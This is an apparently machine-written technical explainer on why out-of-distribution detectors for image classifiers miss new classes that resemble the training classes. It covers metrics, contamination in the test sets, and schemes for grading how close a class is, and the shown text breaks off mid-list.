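# Why feature-geometry detectors miss new classes that resemble the training classes

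## What the detectors measure and what they are asked to catch

An image classifier gives every image a label from its training set. If none of those labels is right, it still picks one, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such images. A second rule runs alongside the classifier, scores how familiar each image is, and flags those that score below a threshold. The classes in the training set are the known classes, and their images are in-distribution. The rule should flag images from new classes, which are absent from the training set. Many of these rules are feature-geometry detectors, which score an image by its position in the network's internal representation relative to the training images.

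How well this works depends heavily on the new class. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a detector of this kind, which refines distance to the class averages, on classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random known-class image scores as more familiar than a random new one; guessing gives 50%. Averaged over three networks, the detector reached 96.82% on species photographs from iNaturalist and 73.02% on SSB-hard, a set of 980 other categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the detector wrongly accepted 16% of the iNaturalist images and 76% of the SSB-hard images.

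The AUROC gap between iNaturalist and SSB-hard was about 28 points on ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), 20 on Swin-B and 23 on ViT-B (both transformers), so the averages are not the result of one bad network. The simplest score, the classifier's own top probability, got 87.68% on iNaturalist and 70.83% on SSB-hard in the same tests. The feature-geometry detector improved on it by nine points on iNaturalist but only two on SSB-hard, where improvement was most needed.

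### The classifier and its two simplest scores

A deep classifier has two parts. The first, which holds nearly all of the network, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features: 2,048 of them in ResNet-50, 768 in ViT-B. The second is a single linear layer. For each known class $k$ it holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and it computes a raw output, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

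The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of $h(x)$ over the training images of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training images.

The logits and probabilities depend on the image only through $h(x)$. If a new image and a known one have the same features, they also have the same logits and probabilities, so no rule based only on these three quantities can tell them apart.

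Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the standard simple score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$. The MSP can be low for a clear image of a known class if another known class resembles it. Suppose a three-class network has two classes for husky-like breeds and gives a clear photograph of a husky the logits 10, 10 and 0. The MSP is 0.50. If the network gives an unfamiliar object the logits 4, 0 and 0, the MSP is 0.96, so the unfamiliar object appears more likely to belong to a known class than the husky does. The maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, is 10 for the husky and 4 for the unfamiliar object, which ranks them correctly.

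Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used this reasoning in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* to argue for the maximum logit on problems with many classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on the Places365 scene dataset, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The gain was two points on ImageNet and 0.14 on CIFAR-10, which has ten quite distinct classes. The advantage has not carried over to newer architectures. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, the maximum logit still beats MSP on ResNet-50 (84.40% against 81.61%) but loses on Swin-B (72.32% against 79.61%) and ViT-B (77.50% against 81.04%). Both are worth computing as baselines, since doing so takes almost no extra computation.

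### Neural collapse

The case for looking at the features themselves comes largely from a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho found in convolutional classifiers (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). They trained three families of network on seven image datasets and continued training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In that late phase, the features of the training images settled into a simple arrangement, which the paper describes with four properties. Here $C$ is the number of known classes, and the arrow means "approaches as training goes on".

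1. Variation within each class vanishes, so that every training image's features end up at its class mean:
$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top \to 0$$
2. The class means spread out symmetrically. They become equally distant from the global mean, and the angle between any two of them, seen from there, becomes the same and as wide as possible:
$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\tfrac{1}{C-1} \quad \text{for } c \neq c'$$
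3. Each class's weight vector in the linear layer comes to point the same way as its class mean:
$$\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|} \to 0$$
4. The classifier's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean:
$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c) \to \arg\min_c\,\|h-\mu_c\|$$

For three classes, the second property gives a flat three-pointed star with 120° between the arms. The angle is about 96° for ten classes and within a tenth of a degree of 90° for a thousand.

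If the features of every known-class image lie at one of $C$ points, an image whose features lie anywhere else is suspect. Feature-geometry detectors all rely on this idea, but they differ in whether they measure the deviation by the distance to the nearest class mean, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which training features vary, the angle to a class mean, or the vector's length.

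This inference has two weaknesses, however. First, Papyan and colleagues computed their statistics on training images, but a detector has to judge images that were not used in training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not hold on test images, for example with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. New images of a known class therefore scatter around the class mean, and the threshold has to be loose enough to accept most of them. Second, the symmetric arrangement of $C$ class means needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so ViT-B's 768 features are too few for ImageNet's thousand classes.

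The picture still roughly holds for test images. Kim and Yoon sorted each test image's distances to all the class means and found that known-class images typically had one short distance, then long ones of similar length. For new images, the gap between the shortest distance and the rest was smaller. This is enough for a detector to work with, because it only needs known images to be closer to a class mean than new ones are, not exactly on it.

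The more serious weakness is that the four properties describe only where training moves the training images. The claim that images from new classes land elsewhere is a separate assumption, and nothing in the training objective enforces it.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's raw scores mean little by themselves. Their order matters, and both standard measures describe it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC on that noise was still 90%, because genuine digits mostly scored even higher.

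A detector might rank 24 images from most to least familiar, 20 from known classes and 4 from new classes, and place the new-class images 5th, 14th, 21st and 24th.

| Place of the new image | Known images ranked above it | Accepted when 95% of known images are? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th | 4 of 20 | yes |
| 14th | 12 of 20 | yes |
| 21st | 18 of 20 | yes |
| 24th | 20 of 20 | no |

AUROC is the share of known–new pairs in which the known image ranks higher. Here that is 4 + 12 + 18 + 20 = 54 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 67.5%. FPR95 is the share of new images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images, here 19 of the 20. The 19th known image is in 22nd place, so the detector also accepts three of the four new images, and the FPR95 is 75%. A better detector has a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95.

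AUROC and FPR95 can change by quite different amounts. If the last new image moves up from 24th to 22nd, past two known images, AUROC falls slightly, to 65%, but FPR95 jumps to 100%, because the threshold now has to drop below all four new images to include the 19th known one. FPR95 depends on the least familiar-looking known images, so a few odd ones can change it a lot. The jumps are smaller with test sets of thousands of images, but FPR95 still depends on those least familiar-looking ones.

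These definitions treat known-class images as the positives, so a true positive is a known image accepted and a false positive is a new image accepted. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses FPR in this sense, as does every FPR95 quoted from here on. Other work, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark whose test protocol Kim and Yoon followed, defines new images as the positives. AUROC stays the same under this definition, because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores counts the same pairs. FPR95 changes, becoming the share of known images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the new ones. In the ranking above, catching all four new images means flagging 16 of the 20 known ones, so FPR95 would be 80% instead of 75%. FPR95 values from two papers are therefore comparable only if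 both papers define the positives the same way.

Neither measure accounts for how often new classes appear in use. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if new classes are rare enough.

### Near and far, and the kinds of shift

A new class is near if its images resemble those of the known classes, and far if they do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count a bottle from CIFAR-100 as near and a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset as far. "Near" is a fairly coarse label in this benchmark. A bottle is not much like a frog or a truck, but it counts as near because its image, like the training images, is a small photograph of a single object.

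For ImageNet, they could not separate near test sets from far ones by content, since a thousand varied classes leave almost nothing clearly far away. Instead, they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. SSB-hard is in the near group because detectors did badly on it, so Kim and Yoon's finding that a newer detector also does badly is not independent evidence that resemblance is the cause. The figures do show how large the gap remains.

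Even when datasets are grouped as near or far by content, the far ones are not always easier to detect. Kim and Yoon's detector on a CIFAR-10 network scored 87.73% on CIFAR-100, which is near, but only 85.18% on house numbers, which are far. MSP on a CIFAR-100 network scored 82.22% on Tiny ImageNet, which is near, and 74.45% on handwritten digits, which are far. A detector's score uses only closeness in a particular network's features, which is separate from how similar the images look to a person.

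Nearness describes how much an input has changed, but shifts also differ in what has changed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates two cases by which probability distribution changes. In a semantic shift, the classes themselves differ, so the distributions of both labels and images change, as when a classifier of animals is shown a car. In a covariate shift, only the distribution of images changes and the labels stay valid, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

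A detector for new classes should flag the car and accept the blurred dog. But Yang and colleagues give medical imaging as an example where one may want a model to reject any image that differs from its training images, even if the image belongs to a known class. A detector cannot meet both goals with one threshold on one score.

Many test sets mix a change in class with a change in appearance. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in class, but also in colour, texture and composition, so a detector that flags them may be responding to either change. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, so the difference in appearance is small. A good score on that pair is therefore better evidence that the detector is responding to a new class.

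*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) adds a kind of input that is hard to place on the near–far scale. The paper divides an image's features into invariant features, which belong to the object (a beak, the shape of a claw), and environmental features, which tend to accompany it. A spurious OOD input has a familiar environment but no known object. One example is a photograph of a boat on water, given to a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds and has mostly seen waterbirds on water. The boat is a semantic shift and is nothing like a bird, but the classifier learned from images in which water usually accompanied the waterbird label. An indoor photograph of a cat, with no bird, water or woodland, would be an ordinary new input.

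Some of the relevant evidence comes from work on open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set-up, in which a network trains on $K$ of a dataset's $N$ classes and is tested on all $N$. The network must classify images from the $K$ classes correctly and reject the rest. For a classifier, this is the same problem as OOD detection, and Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between the two fields mainly to habit. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, where OOD researchers take the unfamiliar images from other datasets. They also discourage the use of extra training data, which some OOD methods depend on.

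Splitting one dataset into known and new classes minimizes the change in appearance, so the detector has to respond to the class. But the resulting problems are often tiny, such as six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as new. Using separate datasets allows a realistic scale, but the detector can then respond to differences in appearance. Methods seem to carry over from one setting to the other. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that their performances were strongly correlated.

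### The assumption under test

Every feature-geometry detector assumes that an image from a new class produces features far from those of every known class. Neural collapse does not establish whether this is true. The assumption evidently holds well enough for most of the iNaturalist photographs, since the detector reached an AUROC near 97%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean after allowing for the spread of the training features, gave an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by fur, legs and a face, all of which dogs also have. Training therefore did not require the network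 to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the features of the two overlapped heavily.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived, since a classifier that has seen only the known classes cannot be expected to represent what sets other classes apart. But the iNaturalist figure suggests that the approach's premise holds for many new classes and fails for some. Someone who has to rely on such a detector needs to know which classes those are, and whether they can be identified before the detector misses them.

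## Choosing new classes for a test and removing contaminated ones

A test of new-class detection only works if its "new" images contain no known class, but in many standard test sets, a large share of these images contain one. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets then commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They ignored unclear images and counted how many of the rest showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

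| Test set | Images that show a known class |
| --- | --- |
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals, fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Given these figures, wrong labels may account for a good part of the gap that Kim and Yoon measured between iNaturalist and SSB-hard. If the contaminated images score like ordinary ImageNet images, even a perfect detector reaches an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard, with an FPR95 of about 40%, while its AUROC on iNaturalist could be almost 99%. Kim and Yoon's detector got 73% on SSB-hard and 97% on iNaturalist. The estimate is rough because known objects in the contaminated images are often small or in the background, which makes the images score as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet images, and because Kim and Yoon's version of SSB-hard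 has 980 classes, while Bitterwolf and colleagues describe 1,000.

Known objects get into a test set in two ways. In categorical contamination, a test class overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In incidental contamination, the class is new but an image also shows a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Comparing class names can catch only categorical contamination.

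Contamination also lowers the scores of good detectors more than those of bad ones. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a new class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, and its high MSP counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance, so the contaminated set had hidden part of the feature-geometry detector's advantage.

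*COSTARR* (2025), which proposes an open-set detector, also finds known ImageNet content in some Places images that its detector accepted and a competing one flagged. It excludes test sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results.

### Where to take the new classes from

Building a cleaner near-class test takes four steps.

1. Take candidate classes from the source that supplied the training images, so that framing, resolution and image processing stay the same.
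2. Compare the candidates with the known classes, and drop any that overlap in meaning or that people cannot tell apart by sight.
3. Look at every remaining image. Remove it if a known object is visible anywhere, or if the new object is not.
4. Keep a record of each class and image removed, with the reason, so that others can see whether the hard cases went out with the contaminated ones.

The easiest option is to train on CIFAR-10 and test on CIFAR-100. This pair keeps appearance roughly constant, but it doesn't control how close the new classes are to the training classes, and the 32-by-32-pixel images show little detail. The classes also need to be checked for overlap. CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks from both its automobile and truck classes, so CIFAR-100's pickup trucks are new by definition, but few users would mind if a detector made the error of accepting one as a truck. Pickup trucks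 make up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so they hardly affect the overall AUROC, but they could easily top a list of the hardest classes. It is best to decide before testing whether to count them as a new class.

Holding classes out of a single dataset, as open-set researchers do, gives tighter control, especially with a bird or aircraft dataset, whose classes are mutually exclusive by design. But these datasets are small. CUB-200, the usual bird dataset, has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *ICONIC-444* that such small datasets usually require a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may already include the held-out classes or similar ones.

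The images of a held-out class must also be excluded when fitting the detector's class means, covariance estimate and any other statistics. This is easy to overlook when the classifier and the detector are separate programs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted a class as new although the detector had been fitted on that class's training images. The detector therefore treated the class as normal, which inverted the scores. Checking whether the class overlaps its neighbours in feature space does not catch this mistake, because the leaked class can form a separate cluster.

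For a classifier trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, the natural source of test classes is the rest of ImageNet-21K. It has thousands of candidate classes, and its images were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, so appearance is fairly well controlled. But some of these classes may not be really new.

### Removing overlapping classes: ImageNet-OOD

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. ImageNet-1K has a class "dough", and ImageNet-21K has a class "pastry dough", which is a kind of dough. Deleting the thousand known classes from ImageNet-21K leaves "pastry dough" in place, and it appeared in ImageNet-O as a new class.

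*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) used the WordNet hierarchy to remove such cases. It excluded every broader and narrower term of a known class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". It also excluded everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones there. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not list cattle as a kind of herbivore, so a search for broader terms misses the overlap.

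Another rule removes candidate classes that fit a broader version of a known class. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might equally well have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat, though new by its label, is arguably another example of "animal". Yang and colleagues widened each known class to the most general category that still excluded the other known classes, and removed candidates that fell inside these categories.

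Removing related terms and organisms left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against every known class would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore compared only sister classes, which share a direct parent in WordNet, as "microwave" and "coffee maker" do. This left 13,831 pairs, which they judged by hand from example images. A viola, for instance, looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, so ImageNet's labellers probably mixed them up, and "viola" cannot serve as a new class.

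The sister comparison misses classes that are far apart in WordNet but look the same in photographs. An aqualung is breathing equipment and a scuba diver is a person, yet nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. To find such cases, Yang and colleagues reviewed the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images in a ResNet-50's feature space. They spent about 20 hours selecting classes and 6 on the final review, and ended with 31,807 images in 637 classes. At that pace they cannot have examined every image closely, so some incidental contamination may remain.

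The rules also remove many of the hardest near classes. About 400 of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals, including well over a hundred dog breeds, so the closest new classes are often other breeds and species. The rule against organisms excludes all of these. The published list contains no animals, though it still has a few occupations, such as nurse and astronaut, which WordNet also categorizes as organisms. Some close pairs remain among foods and objects, such as lime and the known class "lemon", or toaster oven and "toaster".

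The rule about coarser boundaries has a similar effect. Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks almost completely failed to detect dogs as a new class. One could describe it as separating animals from two kinds of vehicle, so the rule would have excluded dogs from the test as ambiguous. ImageNet-OOD is a good test for new kinds of object, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will detect a new species.

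### Checking every image: NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a person must check every image for a test set to be both clean and hard, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. Their test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Over half the classes are species, and most of the others are foods, household objects and scenes.

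They read the class names strictly when deciding what counts as new. For example, one ImageNet class is labelled both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name covers only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan is still an orangutan, so it cannot count as new. They then inspected the images themselves instead of hiring labellers. To help them remember the thousand classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They removed any image that showed even part of a known object, any doubtful image, and any that lacked the new object, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

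NINCO is organized by class, so it shows which classes detectors fail on. The table gives the FPR95 for some of the hardest classes and for three on which the results from two networks disagree. Both networks, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network), were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| New class | ViT-B, MSP | ViT-B, Mahalanobis | ViT-B, best of 11 detectors | ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis |
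| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | 90% | 91% | 88% | 87% |
| Donuts | 81% | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Marbled newt | 90% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 59% | 8% | 4% | 92% |
| Redbreast sunfish | 76% | 2% | 1% | 81% |
| Windsor chair | 97% | 16% | 13% | 97% |

Fur seals are mistaken for sea lions, spiders for barn spiders and donuts for bagels, and none of the eleven detectors works well on these classes with the ViT. For the silverfish, sunfish and chair classes, Mahalanobis distance catches most images on one network and misses most on the other, so their difficulty depends on the network's features as well as on how much the class resembles a known one. Averages hide these differences between classes. The ViT with Mahalanobis distance had the lowest mean FPR95 of all the combinations tested, 27.5%, but still accepted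 nearly every fur seal. Most classes have about 100 images, so differences of a few points between classes mean little.

The fur seal images contain enough information to distinguish them from sea lions. A ViT trained to classify all ImageNet-21K classes, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of the images correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

Krumpl and colleagues warn that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have been trained on the classes in ImageNet-OOD, which would inflate their scores. The ViT in the table was pretrained on fur seals, but its detector still missed them. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared pretrained networks with others on NINCO classes that are in ImageNet-21K and on NINCO classes that are not. Pretraining helped about as much on both. Prior exposure to a class therefore seems to matter less here than feared, though it is still worth reporting what data a network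 was pretrained on.

NINCO's weakness is that its images come from wildlife photography, food datasets, web searches and other sources, so a detector may respond to the change in appearance between sources instead of the new class. ImageNet-OOD controls appearance better but has no animals, so it is useful to test on both sets.

### Why ImageNet-O misranks models

Another way to obtain hard images is to select them using a network's outputs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-O by removing the ImageNet-1K classes from the larger collection and keeping images on which a particular ResNet-50 was highly confident. The resulting 2,000 images are hard for MSP on that network by construction.

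Suppose two classifiers each wrongly accept 30 of 100 new images, and 15 of those images are the same for both. If the test keeps only the 30 images that the first classifier accepted, its error rate is 100% and the second's is 50%. The second looks twice as good, although the two were equal on the original 100 images. Similarly, on ImageNet-O, a network that shares many of the ResNet-50's mistakes looks worse than an equally good network that makes different ones, and a detector that doesn't use the top probability has an advantage over MSP.

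*Natural Adversarial Examples* argues that ImageNet-O images are also hard for networks that were not used to select them. That makes the set a usable source of difficult images, but it can rank networks fairly only if the selection raised every network's error equally. Selecting for high confidence also tends to favour contaminated images, since confidence is justified when the picture contains a known object. Rankings on the set also depend on the metric. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, compared architectures using MSP and found that a Dual Path Network came first by AUROC and a ResNet-101 by FPR95.

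### Hard images from labelling mistakes

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found hard images among the labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation set, rather than selecting them by a classifier's score. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a known class.

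Two annotators independently judged each image, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and lists of similar known classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they reached a verdict only if all three agreed. The final set has 655 images from 522 new classes. Of the rest, 962 showed a known class and 980 were too ambiguous to use. Even careful annotators make many mistakes at this task. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but 197 of those did show an ImageNet class.

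Rozumnyi and colleagues also removed the new and ambiguous images from the test's known-class images, which left 48,365. A near-class test needs the same cleaning because FPR95 is very sensitive to odd images among the known ones.

The lowest FPR95 on the new set was 64.4%, across 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. It came from a version of Mahalanobis distance on a large self-supervised network. For ResNet-50, the lowest was 80.2%. NINCO is much easier. With EVA02-L, a large transformer, the lowest FPR95 on the new set was 3.8 times the lowest on NINCO. Contaminated tests and old networks therefore don't fully explain the failure on near classes.

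The set may still exaggerate the problem somewhat, because ImageNet's training images were collected the same way and probably contain similar mistakes. The classifiers may therefore have learned to give some of these new objects the known label. The set also has little more than one image per class, which is too few to tell which classes a detector misses.

### Controlling the camera: ICONIC-444

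Krumpl and colleagues took new photographs instead of reusing existing ones. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects, mostly foods such as grains, nuts and beans, photographed as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The lighting and background are the same throughout, and each image shows a different physical object. To check for cues outside the objects, they trained a network to tell seven almond classes apart with the objects masked out, and it did no better than guessing.

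The team recorded one class at a time and cleaned the machine in between. People who had not taken part then inspected 63,936 of the images and found unexpected objects in 25, or about 0.04%. But nobody on the team could tell wheat varieties apart by eye, so the labels for those classes depend on the suppliers' quality control.

The dataset comes with four classification tasks, ranging from 7 almond classes to 324 foods. For each task, the near classes are foods outside the task, and the far classes are non-food items such as glass and stones. Averaged over the four tasks and two small networks, FPR95 on the near classes was 68.8% for MSP and 48.2% for Mahalanobis distance. The best detector, GRAM, which uses correlations within the network's intermediate layers, got 35.7%. The test sets are also large enough to measure the error at a stricter threshold that accepts 99% of known items, as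 a sorting plant might require. At that threshold, GRAM accepted 54.6% of the near items.

"Near" is again broad, covering every other food in the collection for the wheat task, from rye to sweets, so the average mixes very close classes with quite distant ones. On the almond task, GRAM accepted 90.6% of the wood pellets, even though they are in the far group.

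## Grading how close a new class is to the training classes

The label "near" covers classes with widely varying degrees of closeness to the training classes, so a detector's average performance on a near group is a poor guide to its performance on the closest ones. If each new class instead gets a number for its closeness, testers can compare detection at different degrees of closeness.

Researchers have graded how close a new class is to the training classes using the WordNet hierarchy, labelled attributes, the outputs of the classifier under test, and other networks. Which classes count as close often depends on the source.

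### Distances in WordNet

SSB-hard, the test set on which Kim and Yoon's detector did so badly, is one half of a graded pair. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built the pair as part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. They started from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes and set aside the thousand known ones. For each remaining class $u$, they counted the steps through the WordNet tree to every known class $k$ and added them up:

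$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k)$$

They then sorted the classes by this total and chose 1,000 with low totals as the "Hard" set and 1,000 with high totals as the "Easy" set.

Summing a new class's distances to all the known classes can hide a single close neighbour. Suppose there are only three known classes. A new class at distances 2, 20 and 20 from them has a total of 42, and another at 12, 12 and 12 has a total of 36, so the second counts as closer. But a detector is more likely to accept the first, which is a sister of a known class, as "microwave" is of "coffee maker". Using the smallest distance, 2 against 12, puts the two in the right order. The problem is worse with a thousand known classes, because a single close neighbour is then only one term in a thousand.

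The sum also depends on how broad a class is. Moving from a class to one of its direct subtypes adds one step to the path to every known class that isn't below that subtype in the tree. This usually raises the total by 1,000, so broad classes tend to count as closer than their own subtypes. Broad classes are also more likely to include a known class, as "frozen dessert" includes "ice cream". This may partly explain why so many SSB-hard images show known objects.

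Taking the smallest distance removes both problems with the sum. But WordNet is organized by meaning rather than appearance, so lookalikes such as the aqualung and the scuba diver are still far apart in it.

### Attributes and names for birds, cars and aircraft

For birds, Vaze and colleagues used visible traits. Annotators had labelled every image in CUB-200 for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging the labels within each species gives a matrix with 200 rows and 312 columns, in which each entry is the frequency of one attribute in one species. If $m_i$ is the row for species $i$, the similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their rows, and the grade of a new species $u$ is its similarity to the most similar known species:

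$$S_{ij} = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\|m_i\|\,\|m_j\|}, \qquad g(u) = \max_{k\ \text{known}} S_{uk}$$

This grade uses the closest known class, so it avoids the flaw in the ImageNet split. Vaze and colleagues treated 100 species as known, ranked the other 100 by $g$, and divided those into 32 Easy, 34 Medium and 34 Hard. They merge Medium and Hard when they test a detector.

All attributes count equally towards the similarity score. If two species each have 30 attributes in every image and share 29 of them, their similarity is 29/30, or 0.97, whether they differ in breast colour or in foot colour. The foot covers far fewer pixels than the breast, so a network can more easily miss a difference in foot colour. Few datasets have attribute labels, and collecting them for a new problem is expensive.

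The choice of known species also affects the results. Vaze and colleagues drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the one that made the new species hardest. Detection should therefore be somewhat better on a random split of the bird species than on this one.

The car and aircraft datasets have no such attributes, so the grades come from the class names. An aircraft variant is Hard if a known variant belongs to the same family, as with the A330-200 and A330-300. It is Medium if only the manufacturer matches and Easy if no known class shares its manufacturer. A car is Hard if a known class has the same make, model and body type but a different year. Vaze and colleagues consider the car grades the least reliable, because the names may not reflect how similar the cars look. A new model year can be a complete redesign or almost unchanged.

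### Confusion log probability

Another way to grade a class is to measure how often a classifier confuses it with the known classes. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) introduced the confusion log probability (CLP) for this in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* and used it to sort the CIFAR-100 classes by their similarity to CIFAR-10. Leopards are close because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oak trees and oranges have no counterpart there.

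The calculation uses several classifiers, to reduce the influence of any one network. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, give it in two steps. For an image $x$, average the probability that the $N$ classifiers assign to known class $k$. Then average the result over all images in the new set $D$ and take the logarithm:

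$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^{j}(\hat y = k \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{CLP}_k(D) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\Big)$$

If the classifiers give a known class an average probability of 0.02 on the new images, its CLP is $\log 0.02 = -3.9$. An average of 0.0005 gives −7.6. A CLP nearer zero means more confusion, so the new class is closer to the known one. To get a single grade for one new class, a tester can use only that class's images as $D$ and sum $c_k(x)$ over all known classes before averaging.

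The formula does not show it, but the classifiers must have outputs for the new classes as well as the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the new one, Keshtmand and colleagues report CLP values from −4.80 to −3.53, depending on the known class. These correspond to average probabilities of 0.8% to 2.9%, so the ten known classes together receive at most 29% of the probability. If the classifiers had only ten outputs, the probabilities would add up to 100%, and at least one known class would average 10% or more, giving it a CLP of −2.3 or higher.

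CLP therefore requires labelled training images of the new classes, so it can't grade a class that nobody has collected yet. It also measures the confusion that remains after a network has trained on the new class, but a detector has to work without that training. A detector can therefore fail almost completely on a class with a fairly low confusion rate. For example, a network trained to recognize the fur seals in NINCO rarely mistook them for sea lions, but Mahalanobis distance missed nearly all of them.

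CLP has no natural boundary between near and far. Keshtmand and colleagues set one by hand at −6.5, with a mixed category for pairs of datasets whose values fall on both sides. The values for house numbers against CIFAR-10 range from −7.25 to −6.27, which is mixed under this rule, yet they treat the pair as far. The values also depend on the number of known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the new one, they range from −7.74 to −4.94, well below the range when the two datasets are swapped. At least part of this drop probably occurs because the confusion is spread over a hundred known classes instead of ten.

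### Severity levels from the classifier's own confidence

The tested classifier can also supply the grade. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, sort the new classes by how confident the classifier is on them:

1. Collect 200 images of each new class, and set 150 aside for grading and 50 for testing.
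2. Average the classifier's confidence $\kappa$ over the grading images $G_u$ of each class $u$. This is the class's severity:
$$s(u) = \frac{1}{|G_u|}\sum_{x \in G_u} \kappa(x)$$
3. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, so that each position of the window gives one group.
4. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile as levels 0 to 10.
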